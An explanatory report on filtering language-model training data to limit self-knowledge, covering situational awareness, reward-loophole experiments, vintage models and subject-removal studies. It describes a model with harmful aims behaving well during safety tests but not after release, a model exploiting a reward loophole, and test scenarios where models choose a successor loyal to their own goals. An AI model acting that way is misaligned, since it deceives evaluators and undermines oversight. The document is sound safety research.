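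A related proposal, STEM AI, is to train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internals for signs of reasoning about anything else. Such a model might help with protein folding but couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about both people and AI.

The argument about reviewers also applies to what a model knows about itself, since a safety test is a kind of review. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like itself, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that this information applies to it. A situationally aware model with harmful aims could behave well during tests and differently after release. Papers, textbooks and code are a likely source of the technical detail. In 2023, Berglund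 and colleagues judged that models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness.

Knowing how developers run tests might help a model recognise a test, but knowing how many layers it has wouldn't. Documents about safety tests are hard to separate from documents about architecture, because a developer's report on a new model often covers both.

### Acting on a document from training

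This worry assumes that a model can act on information from its training data that the prompt doesn't mention. The Pangolin experiments tested that ability by having GPT-3 imitate invented chatbots from descriptions alone. When the descriptions were all paraphrased, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as described 17 percent of the time. In a harder version, some documents described Pangolin as a product of a company called Latent, others described it as answering in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's AI assistant. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9 percent.

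Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when the documents are missing. They gave LLaMA-7B extra training on the chatbot descriptions, and gave a second copy the same training without any description of Pangolin. The two training sets differed by less than 10 percent. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each answer and training favours answers with high scores. The prompt asked in English for a film review, and the score was

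R = sentiment + 10 × German,

where sentiment runs from 0 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one, and German is 1 if the answer is in German and 0 if it isn't.

The copy without the Pangolin documents learned to write increasingly positive reviews, and its score levelled off at 0.94. It never found the much larger reward for German. The copy with the documents answered in German 88 percent of the time after 500 training steps, and its average score reached 9.16. In effect, the first copy was a small filtered model, and the missing documents kept it from finding the loophole.

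The loophole was easy to use in this experiment because both copies could already write some German and the descriptions made up a large part of a small training set. A description of a real safety test would be one document among hundreds of millions. Reciting a description was also easier for models than acting on it.

### Vintage models as a natural experiment

Text from before 1931 describes calculating machines but not language models. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a historical cutoff, is therefore a natural experiment in what a model can learn about itself without documents about language models. Researchers build these models for other reasons, mainly to study the past without the influence of later events.

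Talkie, released in 2026 by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes its training data as 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Nearly all of it came from paper, so software had to turn scanned pages into text. The developers avoided modern AI models for this step because such models can insert present-day facts into old documents.

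*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent of the text came from books in Harvard's libraries. The researchers compared TypewriterLM with other vintage models on school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent, and on 1,744 historical events. An answer about an event counted as correct only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question.

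| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Science questions, before post-training | Events before cutoff, after post-training | Events after cutoff, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | not tested | not tested |

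The last column is weak evidence that little later text got into the training data. TypewriterLM could describe only about one in sixteen of the events it should have known, so its training data could include text about many later events that it can't describe.

Some later text got into the training data. TypewriterLM answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals that began before 1913 and kept publishing. The library catalogue had dated later volumes by the year the series started. A volume from the 1960s could mention electronic computers. Luo and colleagues add that Talkie correctly named who was US president in 1936, and that a smaller model trained on old London texts still wrote "Digitized by Google".

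A second measure doesn't depend on the model answering a question. It is the model's surprise at a sentence, in bits per byte:

surprise = loss / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where the loss is the sum of −ln p over the sentence's tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. A 100-byte sentence with a loss of 139 has a surprise of 139 / 69.3, or about 2 bits per byte. The vintage models' surprise at historical events rose around their cutoff dates, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed flat. Researchers could use the same measure on sentences about tokenizers to check whether a vintage model had come across the subject.

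### What a vintage model would say it is

In their main tests, Luo and colleagues evaluate TypewriterLM and Talkie on historical events, science, common sense and following instructions. None of these tests includes questions about what the model is. A vintage model without post-training would probably answer such questions as a person, because the speaker who answers "Who are you?" in old books is nearly always a person or a character.

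Post-training can change that answer. According to Luo and colleagues, leading modern models helped post-train earlier vintage models, either by writing example answers or by scoring the vintage models' own. A modern model could pass on a chatbot's habits this way, including how it describes itself. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that none of the models tested, including Talkie, was fully free of a style that language models share. If the post-trained version of Talkie called itself an AI, the idea could have come from its post-training, so the version without post-training is the better one to ask.

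TypewriterLM's developers tried to avoid this problem. Every answer in its post-training data had to come from a document written before 1913 and could use only words from that document and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge. A version of TypewriterLM then wrote the instructions for most of the rest. Some of the dialogues came from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the members' speeches as the assistant's replies. None of this data would teach the model that it is a language model or what it is called.

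### Whether vintage models can spell

TypewriterLM has its own byte-pair tokenizer, with 32,000 tokens, built from the historical text. Luo and colleagues don't report a spelling test among their main results. But the nanoGPT training experiments give good reason to expect that a vintage model would learn something about the letters in its tokens, because none of the clues in those experiments came from documents about language models.

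Old books also contain spelling information that web pages mostly lack, because scanning software often splits a word where a printed line or column ends, as in "im-possible". The team rejoined many such words, but any they missed would show the model a word in pieces.

TypewriterLM's weights are public, so anyone can run the letter probe on it. A low score would be hard to interpret because it could have several causes. TypewriterLM was trained on far less varied text than a modern model, with more scanning errors, and it scores lower on science than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. A high score would be more informative, since it would mean that a model can learn spelling without web text about tokens.

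### Removing a subject on purpose

A fairer experiment uses modern text and removes one subject from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. A weaker version, used only for the last stage of training, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

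The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models knew little about the removed subject, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can try to restore missing knowledge by training the model further. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards came only from post-training.

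But the filtered models could still use the removed knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results. Adding another safeguard helped with this, though no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined further training with search results.

Filtering out whole documents is crude, because a useful document can contain one unwanted paragraph. A model can also learn from fragments. GPT-2 learned basic French from training on English documents, some of which quoted a few words of French.

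Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They chose to remove medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not. In one version, the network still read the medical tokens, but its predictions of them were not used in training. In the other, a special marker also replaced each medical token, so the network never read the original token.

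They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth as much computing when they replaced the medical tokens, and about one-thirtieth as much when they removed whole documents. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. When the filtered models answered medical questions in their own words, they were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

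The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but the largest model in the study was still small. Both studies removed subjects that a model doesn't need for most of its work, and neither removed documents about AI.

### Removing discussion of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did remove documents about AI, to test whether stories of dangerous AI in the training data make a model more likely to behave that way. Their filter removed any document with a term from lists that included "LLM", "transformer", "OpenAI" and "Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. It also removed documents that mentioned an intelligent machine along with a negative word such as "manipulates". The two rules flagged 9.30 percent of the main training data, which the team replaced with other documents from the same collection.

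The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them harmful but tempting for an AI. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. On one set of questions, the model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful option 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. On a second set, the figures were 40 and 22 percent. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the ordinary model was close to having no preference.

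Adding documents worked better than removing them. A model trained on ordinary data plus stories of AI systems behaving well chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time on the first set and 6 percent on the second. After post-training, models trained on these stories did about equally well with and without the filter.

The experiment doesn't measure whether the filtered model knew less about its own construction. Every question also told the model that it was an AI, so the model never had to work that out.

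The team ran CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter tasks, on the post-trained models. The filtered model scored 28 percent and the ordinary one 33 percent. Despite this gap, results from the five models that the team trained from scratch on different data suggest that documents about AI don't help models with letters.

| Documents about AI | Stories added throughout training | CUTE score |
|---|---|---|
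| Kept | None | 33% |
| Kept | AI behaving well | 31% |
| Kept | AI behaving badly | 26% |
| Removed | None | 28% |
| Removed | AI behaving well | 30% |

Models trained with documents about AI averaged 30 percent on letter tasks, and models trained without them averaged 29 percent. Individual runs differed by more than that, and the team lacked the resources to repeat any run to measure the normal variation. OLMo 3 7B, an ordinary open model of similar size, scored 59 percent. So removing documents about AI has at most a small effect on letter tasks compared with other training choices.

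### A filter for technical documents

A developer who wanted to remove every document that explains how language models work, including their tokenizers, context windows, sizes and settings, could start with a list of terms like the one Tice and colleagues wrote, and add others such as "tokenizer" and "context window". The table shows what such a list would probably do to four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Caught | Missed | Removed by mistake |
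|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers and model cards (developers' summaries of a model's size, training and tests) | Nearly all of them, because they name their subject | Papers on data compression or statistics with the same mathematics | Surveys of other fields that mention a language model once |
| Code | Programs that load a well-known model or library | Programs that refer to a model by a private name | Compilers, which also split text into tokens |
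| Chat logs | Replies that identify the writer as a language model | Replies by a chatbot that never mention it | Stories and essays that people wrote with a chatbot's help |
| News and forums | Articles that name an AI company | Jokes about the r's in "strawberry" | Articles about electrical transformers |

Chat logs are the hardest to filter out, because much recent web text may be unlabelled chatbot output, which you can't identify by searching for a list of terms.

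A numerical example shows the trade-off between missing documents and removing too many. In a hypothetical collection of 1 billion documents, 10 million explain language models. The list of terms flags 99 percent of these and 5 percent of the other documents. The developer can remove every flagged document or, like O'Brien and colleagues in their weaker version, pass the flagged documents to a classifier. In this example, the classifier keeps 90 percent of the documents flagged by mistake, but also 5 percent of the flagged documents that do explain language models.

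| | List of terms only | List and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents removed | 9,900,000 | 9,405,000 |
| Other documents removed | 49,500,000 | 4,950,000 |
| Relevant documents left in | 100,000 | 595,000 |

The list alone removes five irrelevant documents for every relevant one. Adding the classifier prevents most of these mistakes, but leaves in nearly six times as many relevant documents. Even the 100,000 relevant documents that the list alone leaves in are a lot for a well-known fact. GPT-3 learned to act on chatbot descriptions from 300 paraphrases of each, although those made up a much larger share of the training text.

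Token-level filtering would suit this task better. If a long program for an online shop has two lines that call a language model, the developer could hide those lines and keep the rest.

### What the filter would change

Filtering technical documents out of the training data would leave a model with evidence from which it could infer facts about itself, but without the concepts it needs to interpret that evidence. The model would still learn which tokens follow which, but it couldn't explain the pattern because it would have no concept of a tokenizer. A high temperature would still make its output erratic, but the model wouldn't have learned that such a setting exists.

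The filter would affect a model's estimates of its parameter count most, because those estimates rely on published results that the filter removes. It would also remove details that many confabulated answers draw on, such as the widths and layer counts of well-known networks. A model trained on the filtered data might then answer that it doesn't know, or invent something less plausible.

A capable model might reconstruct some of the missing ideas from related subjects, such as data compression and statistics. Also removing documents about these subjects would make the model worse at ordinary technical work.

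### How the knowledge returns

Post-training would bring some of this knowledge back unless the developer filtered that data too. Tice and colleagues trained all their models, including the filtered one, on the same 2.15 million post-training conversations. About 300,000 of these (14 percent) came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The model would also learn its name and maker from post-training or the system prompt.

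Tools would give such a model much more information. A model with a search tool can find its developer's documentation, and the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues indicate that it could use what it found. A coding agent might open a project that contains a tokenizer, or learn from an error message that its request was too long for the context window.

A developer who wanted to keep this knowledge out of a model permanently would have to filter its training data, post-training data, prompts, search results and any files it can open. That may be possible for a system that only predicts how proteins fold, but it would be very hard for a general assistant.

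### What it would cost a programming model

Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the average score on seven tests from 49 to 48 percent. None of the tests covered programming, so this result is weak evidence of how the removal would affect a model meant to write software.

Such a model would have trouble working on any program that uses a language model. It wouldn't know the common libraries, how to divide a long document to fit into a context window, or why a service charges by the token. Instructions in the prompt could supply some of this knowledge, but that would give the model back some of what the filter removed. Filtering mistakes could also harm its other work. For example, web services use "access tokens" to check who is logged in, so a careless list of filter terms could remove a lot of material about online security.

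The developer also couldn't use the model for AI research, including research on making AI safer. The same objection applies to STEM AI.

### The case for and against

The best argument for filtering is that its effect lasts. A developer can train a finished model not to discuss its construction, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can bring it out again. Giving a model knowledge it never learned is much harder. Filtering also takes little compute, and a developer can still teach the model good behaviour afterwards. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, so a developer could probably teach a filtered model to decline questions about how it works.

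That durability mainly protects against outsiders who retrain a model. Situational awareness is a worry about the model itself while it is in use, and a deployed model doesn't retrain itself on papers about tokenizers. It gets new information from its prompt, its tools and the files it opens, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were weakest when information reached them this way. A filter would therefore work much better for a model with no tools and a tightly controlled prompt than for an agent that works on its own for hours.

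A model's ignorance about itself can also hurt users. A model that has never come across the idea that it reads tokens might not warn someone that its letter counts may be wrong, or run a program to count the letters. It might also claim to be a person, which would be worse than giving a wrong parameter count.

Filtering could be more selective. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be worth removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, since these could help a model work out when someone is observing it. A filter that removed only such documents and descriptions of particular safety tests would keep most of what a programming model needs, including everything about tokenizers.
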